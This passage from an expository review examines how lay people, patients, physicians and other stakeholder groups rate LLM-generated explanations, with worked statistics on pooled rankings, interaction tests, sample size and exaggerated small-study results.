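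Some people rush or guess, and the basic model gives their choices the same weight as anyone else's. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) proposes a version that also estimates how reliable each rater is. This should reduce the effect of careless answers. But when a study includes several stakeholder groups, the model may rate careful people with unusual tastes as unreliable, and could then discount a minority's preferences.

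### A ranking that nobody holds

The basic Bradley–Terry model assumes that each explanation has the same strength for everyone. Suppose instead that 60 applicants like the letter best, then the template, then the chart, while 40 engineers rank them in the opposite order. The table shows how many people in each group make each choice.

| Choice | Applicants (60) | Engineers (40) | Everyone (100) |
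|---|---|---|---|
| Letter over template | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Template over chart | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Letter over chart | 56 | 3 | 59 |

In the pooled results, participants prefer the template to the letter by 60 to 40 and to the chart by 70 to 30, and they prefer the letter to the chart by 59 to 41. The pooled ranking is template, letter, chart, which matches neither group's ranking. The template comes first because both groups like it nearly as much as their favourite and strongly dislike the format they rank last.

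The template is a sensible compromise if the bank can send only one format, but if it can send two, a manager who follows the pooled ranking will give everyone their second choice.

The smaller a group is, the more easily a single overall ranking can hide its preferences. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) gives an example in which one such ranking hides two patterns of preference, one with 90% of the weight and the other with 10%. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) recommends looking for several rankings instead of one when preferences are divided.

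The simplest approach is to analyse each stakeholder group separately, but people's preferences may not follow their job titles. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) instead groups people by their choices, using a mixed Bradley–Terry model in which the compared items have different strengths for each type of user. This method needs many choices per person, since three choices are little evidence of anyone's preferences.

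### Twelve against four

Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) made an early comparison of LLM narratives with charts in *LLMs for XAI*. They recruited 20 people through Prolific and showed each 12 explanations of predictions about house prices or students' performance. Six were narratives that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written from SHAP scores, and six were bar charts for the same cases. Participants rated every explanation on five-point scales.

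| What participants rated | Narrative | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Their own understanding of the algorithm | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| Usefulness | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| Help in deciding when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| Clarity | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| Level of detail | 4.17 | 2.99 |

At the end, 12 people said they preferred the narratives overall and four preferred the charts. The remaining four had no preference.

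A sign test shows how surprising this split would be if neither format were more popular. It leaves out the four people without a preference and treats each of the other 16 as a fair coin toss. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses. The number with at least 12 heads is:

1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1 = 2,517

This is 3.8% of the total. The two-sided p-value is twice as large, about 0.08, because it also includes equally lopsided results in favour of the charts.

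Participants in the pilot leaned towards narratives, but this doesn't establish that people in general prefer them, nor does it show that the formats are equally popular. Among people who have a preference, the 95% confidence interval for the share who favour narratives runs from 48% to 93%, which includes both an even split and a large majority. Participants also leaned towards narratives when asked which format was easier to understand (11 to 5) and which was more informative (12 to 6), but the same test gives p-values of 0.21 and 0.24.

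Without the "no preference" option, the four undecided people would have had to make an essentially arbitrary choice, and the result could have been anything from 16 to 4 (p = 0.01) to 12 to 8 (p = 0.50).

Participants also saw better narratives than users normally would. The researchers generated 30 narratives for each of the six cases and showed participants the ones they had themselves rated best. Average quality was lower, especially for GPT-3.5, which scored 1.2 out of 2 for correctness. The LLMs also received the average value of each input, so they could compare a house with a typical one. This might help explain why the largest gap in the ratings was for detail.

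Zytek and colleagues call the study a pilot and plan a larger one, but they still conclude that LLM narratives can improve users' understanding. They measured understanding only with self-ratings. Other researchers tend to omit such caveats when they cite a result. For example, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* says that the pilot "showed user preference for LLM narratives over SHAP plots", and presents feedback from its own fraud analysts as extending that finding.

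Other studies support a general preference for prose. Besides SHAP narratives, the XAIstories experiments tested narratives based on counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed a decision. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, general users found these more convincing than the counterfactuals alone in 90% of cases, nearly the same share as for SHAP narratives. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) found that about 80% of respondents considered its data stories coherent, compared with 66% for SHAP plots on one type of question. The stories had no advantage on privacy, so the preferred format can depend on which quality researchers ask about.

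*On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024) reviews two more experiments. In one, 97 people clearly preferred explanations by Llama 2 to conventional ones for three kinds of recommender, and said they liked the detail and background information. In the other, 94 people read ChatGPT's explanations of film recommendations. They did not find explanations based on their own tastes more persuasive than generic ones, except when the film had been picked at random. People may therefore value the detail in LLM explanations more than the personalization.

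### What different groups ask for

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, report that the people involved in hiring differ strongly in which explanation format they prefer. They interviewed two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives about a system that matches people with vacancies. Each participant discussed three explanations, which were a text by ChatGPT, a diagram of the links between candidates and jobs, and a bar chart.

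The candidates wanted a short text with facts such as salary and travel time at the top, so they could dismiss unsuitable jobs quickly. The recruiters also wanted text, but disagreed about its length. One liked a longer text because it gave more to talk about on the phone with clients, and the other thought three short paragraphs were enough. The company representatives preferred a simplified diagram, which they could take in at a glance. Nobody found the bar chart very useful.

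The interviews are most valuable for the reasons participants gave for their preferences. A forced choice might have shown that recruiters like text, but not that they would use it as a script. The researchers had expected people who knew about AI to prefer the diagram, but a candidate with a lot of AI knowledge chose the text, and the company representatives, who did not have a strong AI background, chose the diagram. The researchers suspect that experience reading charts matters more than AI knowledge.

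Two people per group is very little evidence of what recruiters or companies in general want. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, both people sharing a preference would be compatible with only 16% of the wider group sharing it. The groups also read different explanations. The one for companies was more abstract, and the company representatives had to reread it several times before they understood it. Candidates might have preferred the diagram too if they had received the companies' version.

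Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* by showing everyone the same designs. They studied a system at BMW that recommends how much of a repair bill the company should pay as a gesture of goodwill when the warranty no longer applies. The stakeholders were the assessors who decide on requests for these payments, the IT specialists who run the system, and the managers, auditors and business specialists who check that it follows company policy.

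In a first survey, 36 participants rated how useful they would find several types of explanation. The median answer was "agree" for almost every type. Only feature importance, which covers methods such as SHAP, scored higher, with a median of "strongly agree" outside the assessor group. The researchers suspect that many participants did not understand how the methods differed.

In the second survey, 23 people chose among four presentations of SHAP scores, two charts and two texts. Software assembled the texts from the scores without an LLM. The most popular was a text that contrasted the reasons for and against paying and compared the recommendation with the amount the dealer had requested. Its share of the votes was significantly higher than the 25% expected by chance, both overall and among the assessors.

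The researchers had not expected this preference for text. But the other text explanation, a plain list of the same kind of factors, was not the favourite. People may therefore have liked the comparison with the dealer's request more than the text format.

The agreement between groups is also weaker than it looks. The paper's confidence intervals are centred on 50% for all 23 people and 64% for the 11 assessors. These percentages can only be approximate, because 23 single votes can't split evenly. If they are roughly right, the winning text got about seven votes from assessors and only four or five from the other 12 people. Haas and colleagues report no significant preference for the text among IT specialists or policy staff on their own. BMW funded the study and employed two of the researchers, but the researchers state that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

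*Looking Through the Deep Glasses* (Spitzer, Celis and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of generating answers with GPT-3.5. Five AI experts and six domain experts, who mostly worked in sales and management, asked the LLM about a model that predicts the cost of a polymer product. Each question produced two answers, shown side by side in random positions. For one answer, the LLM had a full analysis of the model in its prompt, and for the other, it looked up only the parts it needed. Participants chose an answer and rated their satisfaction with each, which would reveal cases where both were poor.

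Participants chose the answers based on the full analysis about 54% of the time. Average satisfaction was nearly equal, at 66.4% for the full analysis and 66.6% for the lookup version, but domain experts rated the full-analysis answers higher (68% to 64%), while AI experts rated the lookup answers higher (70% to 66%). This resembles the invented example of applicants and engineers, in which pooling the groups hid a disagreement.

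The gap of four percentage points may also not reflect a real difference between the groups. It is at most a fifth of a point on the five-point scale, each group had no more than six people, and the paper reports no significance tests. Participants could type their own questions as well, so if AI experts asked more technical ones, the two groups were judging different answers.

### Text steered towards a profession

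Knowing what a group prefers is useful only if a system can produce it. When a prompt simply names the audience, LLMs often produce a generic explanation with a token reference to the reader. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, tried to tailor explanations more closely by changing the model's internal activations as it generates text.

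The researchers started with answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and assumed that people who answer questions about game development are game developers. An LLM listed features of each group's style and knowledge, such as "includes code snippets" or "understands game development". For each of the most typical features, the researchers gave the model a statement and its negation and recorded the difference in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They then added a weighted sum of these differences to the activations while the model wrote an explanation. They also put the same features in the prompt.

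Three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers judged the explanations. Each judge read three explanations for each of 50 questions, in shuffled order. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, generated one explanation with only a prompt naming the group, one with an older steering method, and one with the new method.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Prompt only | Older steering | New steering |
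|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the group | 3.12 | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Plausible | 4.56 | 2.75 | 3.87 |
| Helpful to the group | 4.03 | 2.70 | 3.64 |

The new method produced text that was clearly better tailored, but the experts found it less plausible and less helpful than text from the simple prompt. For example, its explanation of DNA for game developers compared DNA to a game's code, then gave advice about writing comments in that code, and never mentioned the molecule's structure or how cells make proteins. The simple prompt's explanation covered both, and its only tailoring was a closing sentence about using genetics in games.

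Helpfulness fell mainly on everyday questions, from an average of 4.04 to 3.39. On science questions it went from 4.01 to 3.90, which was not a significant difference. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that tailoring may be more useful when the subject is difficult. They conclude that their method offers the best balance because it has the highest average across the three ratings, 3.88 against 3.81 for the prompt. But one of those ratings is tailoring itself. For a reader who cares only about getting a helpful and believable explanation, the prompt is the better choice.

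Nine judges is a small sample, even though they gave 450 ratings of each kind for each method, and their agreement was low to moderate. They also judged how helpful a text would be for their profession, so a biologist was partly guessing what other biologists want.

Each expert read only text written for their own profession, so the study can't show that biologists prefer text written for biologists to text written for philosophers. To test that, researchers would have to give each profession the others' explanations too, without saying who each one was written for.

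## Comparing stakeholder groups

To compare professions fairly, researchers need to give them the same texts and the same task, and use a measure that means the same thing to each group. They then have to test whether the groups' gains differ from each other. Many test only whether each group gained, which doesn't show whether one group gained more than another.

### Testing a difference between gains

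Suppose a bank shows 100 applicants and 16 loan officers a set of loan decisions, some with only a chart and some with a chart and an LLM-generated letter. Everyone rates their understanding on a five-point scale. The table gives invented results.

| Group | People | Average gain with the letter | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Loan officers | 16 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

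The officers gained more than the applicants, but their gain isn't statistically significant because there are so few of them. Since the applicants' gain is significant, a researcher might mistakenly report that the letters help novices and not experts.

The right test is of the interaction, which is the difference between the two gains:

interaction = 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10

standard error = √(0.10² + 0.25²) = 0.27

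The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.43, so the letters could be much more useful to officers than to applicants, or the reverse. A non-significant interaction therefore doesn't show that two groups respond alike.

An interaction between stakeholder group and explanation can also depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose the letter raises the share of applicants who answer a question correctly from 20% to 40%, and the share of officers from 70% to 86%. Applicants gained more in percentage points (20 against 16), but the odds of answering correctly rose by about the same factor in both groups (2.7 for applicants and 2.6 for officers). Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

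Comparing gains also cancels out constant differences in how strictly groups rate, just as a within-participant design does for individuals. If a study collects only one rating per text, a group's lower ratings could mean either that it rates more strictly or that it found the text less useful.

### Skin photos and four kinds of AI support

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM explanations on lay people, physicians and medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, but the design and results below come from the December 2025 preprint.

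In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photos of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI model made a prediction for every photo. Each person judged 12 photos, chosen so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had a much harder task. For each of 12 photos, they typed in their three most likely diagnoses. The photos covered 34 skin conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time on average.

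Each participant received one of four kinds of support:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence
- a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction
- similar photos of the condition the AI had predicted
- a text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, giving reasons for the prediction

Some participants made each diagnosis alone and then again with the AI's help. The others saw the AI's output first, then reconsidered with the output hidden. The researchers used the first text GPT-4V generated for each case. They note that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

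Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of support.

| Support | All photos | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photos | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM text produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. On photos that the AI got wrong, people lost 6.5 points more with the LLM text than with the bare prediction. After adjusting for age, experience and other factors, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss at 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so the effect is probably real but could be small. Overall gains did not differ significantly among the four kinds of support.

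The LLM text came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people kept responding in the same way, the text would beat the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time:

4.8 × *p* > 6.5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.58

This calculation counts all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor. Most of the overall improvement came from people recognising harmless moles.

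Lay people also seemed to pay little attention to the quality of the text. Three dermatologists scored all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, low-scoring LLM texts still helped lay people 11.7 points more than low-scoring heat maps did. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the error by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole did have this feature, which is a well-known warning sign, so a lay reader could not easily see what was wrong with the argument.

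### Why the physicians had little to lose

Without AI, the physicians put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. AI support raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, no kind of support changed their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist wrong advice, even when it comes with a persuasive explanation.

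The difference between the two tasks makes this conclusion much less secure. A lay person who switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one loses a point, while a physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another has also followed bad advice but still scores zero. Since physicians were usually wrong on their own, most of their switches to a wrong AI diagnosis would not have affected their accuracy.

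Suppose that both groups switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when they disagreed with it and it was wrong. If the photos that the AI got wrong were as hard as the rest, accuracy on them would fall by:

lay people: 0.30 × 69.7 = 21 points

physicians: 0.30 × 11.5 = 3.5 points

If lay people and physicians deferred to the AI equally, lay people could therefore show a loss as large as the one in the experiment, while physicians could show a loss that would be easy to miss in a study of 153 people. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whether or not their own had been right.

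The medical students can be compared directly with the physicians because both groups did the same task. The students relied on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only on cases that the AI got right. Their share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and people with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a 2026 article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), describes experience as a firewall against bad advice.

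But this definition of deference partly measures skill. Each physician or student saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who gets 11.5% of cases right without help would miss all of these roughly 70–80% of the time, and so could count as deferential without ever following the AI. Students probably knew less dermatology than physicians, so more of them would count as deferential even if they followed the AI no more often. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others).

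The student results are good evidence that people with different amounts of training use the same AI support differently. They don't show how physicians compare with lay people, because no lay person attempted the physicians' task.

### Did LLM text help one group and hold back the other?

LLM text gave lay people the largest overall gain and physicians the smallest. Physicians gained 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with the LLM text. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the published study, that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction", but the 8.1-point difference was not significant in the preprint (p = 0.27).

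For lay people, LLM text was 2.9 points better than the bare prediction, and for physicians it was 8.1 points worse. The claim that the ranking reverses rests on the difference between these two effects, an interaction of 11.0 points. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range of about −2 to 24 points for this interaction. The reversal may well be real, but the data are also consistent with the same effect in both groups, even before allowing for the different tasks.

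The lead author, Xuhai Xu, suggests in both articles that physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and use the explanation to check it, while lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. A study could do so by asking physicians about diseases they had never encountered and checking whether they responded to LLM text as lay people do.

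Xu and colleagues also report that AI support reduced differences in accuracy between photos of light and dark skin. For lay people, the gap was 3.3 points without AI (p = 0.007) and 1.7 points with it (p = 0.17). As in the invented bank example, one significant and one non-significant result don't establish a change. Each gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the fall of 1.6 points could easily be chance.

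### Confidence and the order of decisions

Physicians' confidence rose significantly only with the heat map and the LLM text, by about 3% each, but the LLM text also made their confidence a better predictor of accuracy. Without AI, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, so confident physicians were hardly more accurate than unsure ones. With LLM text, it was 0.49, a significant improvement (p = 0.018).

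LLM text strengthened the link between physicians' confidence and their accuracy even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other kinds of support weakened it in those cases. For lay people, LLM text also weakened the link when the AI was wrong. The result for physicians matters even if LLM text doesn't improve their diagnoses, because physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. It needs replicating, though, because if the groups were equal in size, only about 38 of the 153 physicians saw LLM text.

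Whether participants saw the AI's output first made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians, but it may have affected deference. When lay people saw the output first, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average, though this was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with LLM text. Columbia DBMI presents this as a vulnerability among physicians, but with 153 physicians spread over eight combinations of support and order, 19 points is only three or four people.

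### Different questions about the same text

In several medical studies, patients or their families judge LLM-generated text, and so do clinicians. This avoids the problem of giving the groups different tasks only if both read the same texts and answer the same questions, and few of these studies meet both conditions.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to summarise notes on 50 children with heart conditions in intensive care. Ten parents and eight cardiologists reviewed the summaries alongside the original notes, with two from each group per summary. The parents all had children with heart conditions but did not see summaries about their own child.

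Parents rated the summaries' helpfulness at about 3.3 on a four-point scale, and the cardiologists rated it at 2.97 (p = 0.007). The parents' score is an average of three questions, including how helpful the summary would be while their own child was in hospital. The cardiologists answered one question, about how helpful it would be for a patient's family, so they were guessing someone else's view. The gap could mean that doctors underestimate what parents can use, or that they noticed problems parents had missed.

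The p-value is also too low. Each group supplied about 100 ratings, but these came from only eight or ten people, and some people rate everything generously. Han acknowledges that the analysis did not account for this. If a fifth of the variation in ratings came from differences between raters, the p-value would rise to about 0.12. The paper also states that physicians judged clinical accuracy less favourably than parents did, but parents rated readability and were not asked about accuracy.

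*Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (Sunshine, Honce and colleagues, 2025) connects the two groups' answers better. Four patients and four neuroradiologists reviewed the same 30 reports and summaries and wrote down the main point of each report. The researchers then checked whether the patients' answers matched the radiologists'.

| Patients' responses | After the original report | After the summary |
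|---|---|---|
| Confident that they understood | 26% | 98% |
| Agreed with the radiologist on the main point | 60% | 74% |

Confidence rose by 72 points and agreement by 14. After reading the summaries, patients were confident nearly every time but still missed the main point about a quarter of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from reading about the same scan twice. The radiologists thought only 10% of the summaries might lead patients to wrong conclusions. Although missing the main point isn't the same as drawing a wrong conclusion, the comparison suggests that experts can't reliably judge what patients will understand.

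The percentages come from only four patients, all aged 55 or over and recruited from a hospital advisory council, so they are weak evidence about patients in general. Comprehension also varies among patients. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), which included 800 patients, those with more education understood the reports better. Among patients with the same level of education, older patients understood them better than younger ones.

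In *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), users and experts rated different pieces of lifestyle advice from a Dutch diary app for people who have or have had cancer. GPT-4o wrote the advice using users' records of their sleep, mood and activities, and pages from a cancer information website. Nineteen users each rated one answer about their own diary. Six information specialists from the website rated a separate random selection of 50 answers, with two specialists rating each answer.

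Users rated the tone at 4.32 out of 5, and experts rated it at 3.73. About a quarter of the experts' comments criticized tone and language, for example by calling the advice condescending, too direct or unsympathetic. The difference in ratings may partly reflect the questions asked. All 19 users had asked what was going well and what they could improve, which invites encouragement. The experts also rated advice on other questions, some of which may have had a worse tone.

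Two developers checked the advice against the diaries and found that 21% of the statements about users' data were inconsistent with that data, yet neither users' nor experts' ratings indicated serious errors. Ng and colleagues suggest that the groups' backgrounds and biases may explain the discrepancy. A simpler explanation for the experts' ratings is that they never saw the diaries, for privacy reasons, and so could not find such errors.

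Molecular tumour boards are groups of specialists who recommend treatments based on the genetics of a patient's cancer. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull (2026) used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to turn the boards' technical recommendations into letters for patients. Seven oncologists evaluated 50 letters, but no patients did. In an earlier study, both lay readers and clinicians assessed letters, but an experienced oncologist had written them.

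The oncologists found at least one critical error, one that could harm the patient, in 5 of 25 letters that the model wrote from instructions alone. When the prompt also included expert-written examples, they found critical errors in 10 of 25, though the increase was not statistically significant. The letters written with examples were nonetheless more similar to an expert's by most automatic measures. Oncologists are qualified to catch a wrong drug recommendation, but they also had to mark where a letter lacked background that a lay reader would need, and they could only guess what that reader would need.

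Studies often ask lay people and clinicians to judge different qualities. In those covered by the meta-analysis *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, lay people rated how well they understood the reports, and clinicians rated the rewritten versions for accuracy and completeness.

| Rating (1 to 5) | Who gave it | Original report | LLM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Lay people | 2.16 | 4.04 |
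| Accuracy | Clinicians | – | 4.45 |
| Completeness | Clinicians | – | 4.53 |

When the same lay people rated both versions, they rated their own understanding 2.00 points higher for the LLM version (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46), a very large gain. The review also found errors in 7.2% of the LLM versions, and clinically significant errors in 0.9%.

Giving patients and clinicians different questions makes sense, because a patient can't notice that a finding is missing and a radiologist can't say whether a lay person would follow the text. But the results can't show which group valued the reports more, or whether clinicians are stricter, because a 4.04 for understanding and a 4.45 for accuracy rate different qualities, even though they use the same scale.

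### Are experts stricter?

The studies provide mixed evidence on whether expertise lowers people's ratings. Experts gave lower scores than lay people in the heart and lifestyle studies. In Feustel and colleagues' comparison of templates and LLM answers, however, experts rated both kinds of text as more useful than lay people did, and were more critical only of factual errors in the LLM answers.

This suggests that experts may be better at telling good texts from bad ones without being stricter in general. Suppose both groups give a text without errors 4.2 out of 5. Lay people give texts with errors the same score because they don't notice the errors, while experts give them 2.7. The gap between the groups' averages then depends on how many texts contain errors:

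gap = share of texts with errors × 1.5

If 7% of texts contained errors, experts' average rating would be only 0.1 points lower. If 40% did, as in the worse set of tumour-board letters, the gap would be 0.6 points, and experts would seem much stricter even though their standard for a good text was the same. This may partly explain why clinicians rated simplified radiology reports so highly.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a fault. In the study by Sunshine and colleagues, the radiologists objected to oversimplified language, such as "lump" for "nodule", in 38% of their comments. The cancer information specialists in the lifestyle study often said that the language was too difficult, while users found it easy to follow. Ng and colleagues suspect that the 19 users were better educated than many of the patients the specialists inform in their work. If so, the specialists' criticism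 was accurate for readers who were not in the study.

Individual differences can be larger than any difference between groups. The six experts' average ratings for correctness ranged from 2.75 to 4.88, and their agreement on tone was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the two experts who rated tone lowest, the experts' average for tone would rise from 3.73 to 3.90, and the gap between experts and users would shrink from 0.59 points to 0.42. With so few experts, the result depends heavily on who takes part.

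Researchers could separate strictness from the ability to spot errors by giving experts and lay people the same mix of accurate texts and texts with planted errors. If experts are simply stricter, they will rate both kinds of text lower than lay people do. If they are better at spotting errors, their ratings will differ more between accurate and faulty texts than lay people's will, which is again an interaction.

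### Two kinds of experience

Even a proper interaction test can produce conflicting results when researchers measure expertise in more than one way. Truss and colleagues added LLM text to charts that explained AI models, and asked participants how often they used AI and how often they used XAI tools. The gain in trust from the text was 0.13 points smaller for each step up the scale of XAI use, but 0.19 points larger for each step up the scale of AI use. The gain in perceived understanding was 0.16 points smaller for each step up the scale of XAI use.

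Truss and colleagues suggest that text helps people who rarely use XAI tools more because they find the charts harder to read. Their data fit this idea, since adding text led to the largest gains for the two charts that people understood least without it. They also mention that some participants may have overestimated how well they understood the charts.

The rating scale may have contributed to the result. Frequent users of XAI tools gave higher ratings in general, so they had less room to increase their ratings on a five-point scale. Frequent AI users did not give higher ratings in general, so the scale would not have limited their gains in the same way. People who use chatbots every day may also be more inclined to believe text written by one, which would explain why their trust increased more, though the experiment did not test this.

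Alternatively, the question about XAI tools may not have measured experience with XAI. It seems unlikely that 59% of a group recruited online, with no technical experience required, use SHAP charts or similar tools every week. Some may have thought that "XAI tools" included ordinary chatbots. Others may tend to choose high answers on any scale, which would give them a high score for XAI use and high ratings before they had read any LLM text.

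The finding about AI use is also the weaker of the two. Over 95% of participants used AI at least weekly, so about six people used it less often. The tests for both measures assumed that, apart from the measured factor, the text had the same effect on everyone. When Truss and colleagues dropped this assumption for their main result, the confidence interval became about 60% wider. A similar adjustment would raise the p-value for AI use and trust from 0.002 to about 0.05, before correcting for the number of factors tested.

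The result for XAI tools is more robust. When each participant's gains were averaged into one value, people who used XAI tools more often tended to gain less in perceived understanding (correlation −0.23, p = 0.010). To find out whether expertise explains this, researchers could replace the question about frequency of use with a short test, given before participants see any LLM text, of whether they can read a SHAP chart correctly.

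## What small samples can and cannot show

Many studies of explanations are small even before researchers divide the participants into groups. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. They found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size, including all 27 purely qualitative studies, and that 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general rather than only the kind of people who took part.

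The standard behind the 68% figure may be a little harsh, because one broad sentence in a paper's abstract or discussion was enough to count against the paper, even if other sentences were careful. Peters and Carman also report no evidence that quantitative studies with broader claims had larger samples (p = 0.061). This is only weak evidence that there is no link, and the link was significant (p = 0.027) when they left out papers without peer review. A more solid finding is that 107 of the 152 studies of lay users showed no sign that researchers had asked participants about their technical background.

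*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study across 82 healthcare studies. Of the purely quantitative studies, 21 (about half) had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those 21 reported sample size as a limitation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) found a higher average of 95 per study across 121 studies in many fields. But a few large studies raise that average, and two-thirds of the studies had fewer than 100 participants.

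A power calculation justifies a sample size much better than custom, which some researchers rely on, because earlier studies may all have been too small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) uses both. It had two groups of 50 people, and it reports a power calculation and points out that the median user study at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, has 20 participants.

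### From 38 people to 572

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a within-participant gain of *d* standard deviations and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed is roughly:

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ d)²

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total, for a study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. For a gain of 0.47, the effect of LLM text on perceived understanding that Truss and colleagues found, this requires a sample of 35.5. Researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, which raises the required sample to 38.

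Now suppose they want to know whether applicants gain more than loan officers, and they expect the difference to be half as large, 0.235 standard deviations. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. The number then doubles again, because each group's average gain has its own error:

n per group ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.235)² ≈ 284

With the same small correction, the study needs 286 people per group, or 572 in total. That is 15 times as many as it takes to detect the original gain.

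Recruiting more applicants can't make up for having too few officers. With 12 officers, statistical power would be only about 13%, even with an unlimited number of applicants. The study would still need about 142 officers to reach 80% power.

The 0.47 figure is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.65. A cautious researcher who planned for the lower bound of 0.29 would recruit nearly 100 people instead of 38.

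Between-participant designs need even more people. According to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people per group, four times as many as Palod and colleagues had in each condition of their exam experiment.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a chatbot that corrects people's misreadings of AI explanations. The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 53 people in each of six conditions, or 318 in total, and they collected 316 valid responses. They assumed a "medium" effect and based the calculation on comparing three conditions within one type of explanation. Testing whether the chatbot helped more with one type than with the other would usually take far more people.

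### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

In a small study, an estimate has to be large to be statistically significant. If the true effect is small, only estimates inflated by chance will be significant, and researchers are most likely to publish these. This is known as the winner's curse. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes two ways to measure the problem. A type M (magnitude) error is the factor by which significant results overstate the true effect, and a type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction.

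The table gives approximate results for many research teams running the same study, assuming that applicants really gain 0.235 standard deviations more than officers.

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9% | 0.80 | 4.2 times | 6% |
| 30 | 15% | 0.51 | 2.7 times | 1.4% |
| 100 | 38% | 0.28 | 1.6 times | Under 0.1% |
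| 286 | 80% | 0.16 | 1.1 times | Almost none |

With 12 people per group, a team that estimated the difference exactly right would get a non-significant result. Any team that got a significant result would have overstated the difference at least threefold, and about one in 16 of those teams would conclude that officers gain more.

These figures are consistent with published ones. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives an average exaggeration of 2.9 times at a power of 13%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) summarises an extreme example from Gelman and Carlin, in which power is 6%, significant results are 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them have the wrong sign.

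The same is true of preferences. In the pilot where 12 people preferred narratives and four preferred charts, a majority would have had to be at least 13 to 3, or 81%, to be statistically significant.

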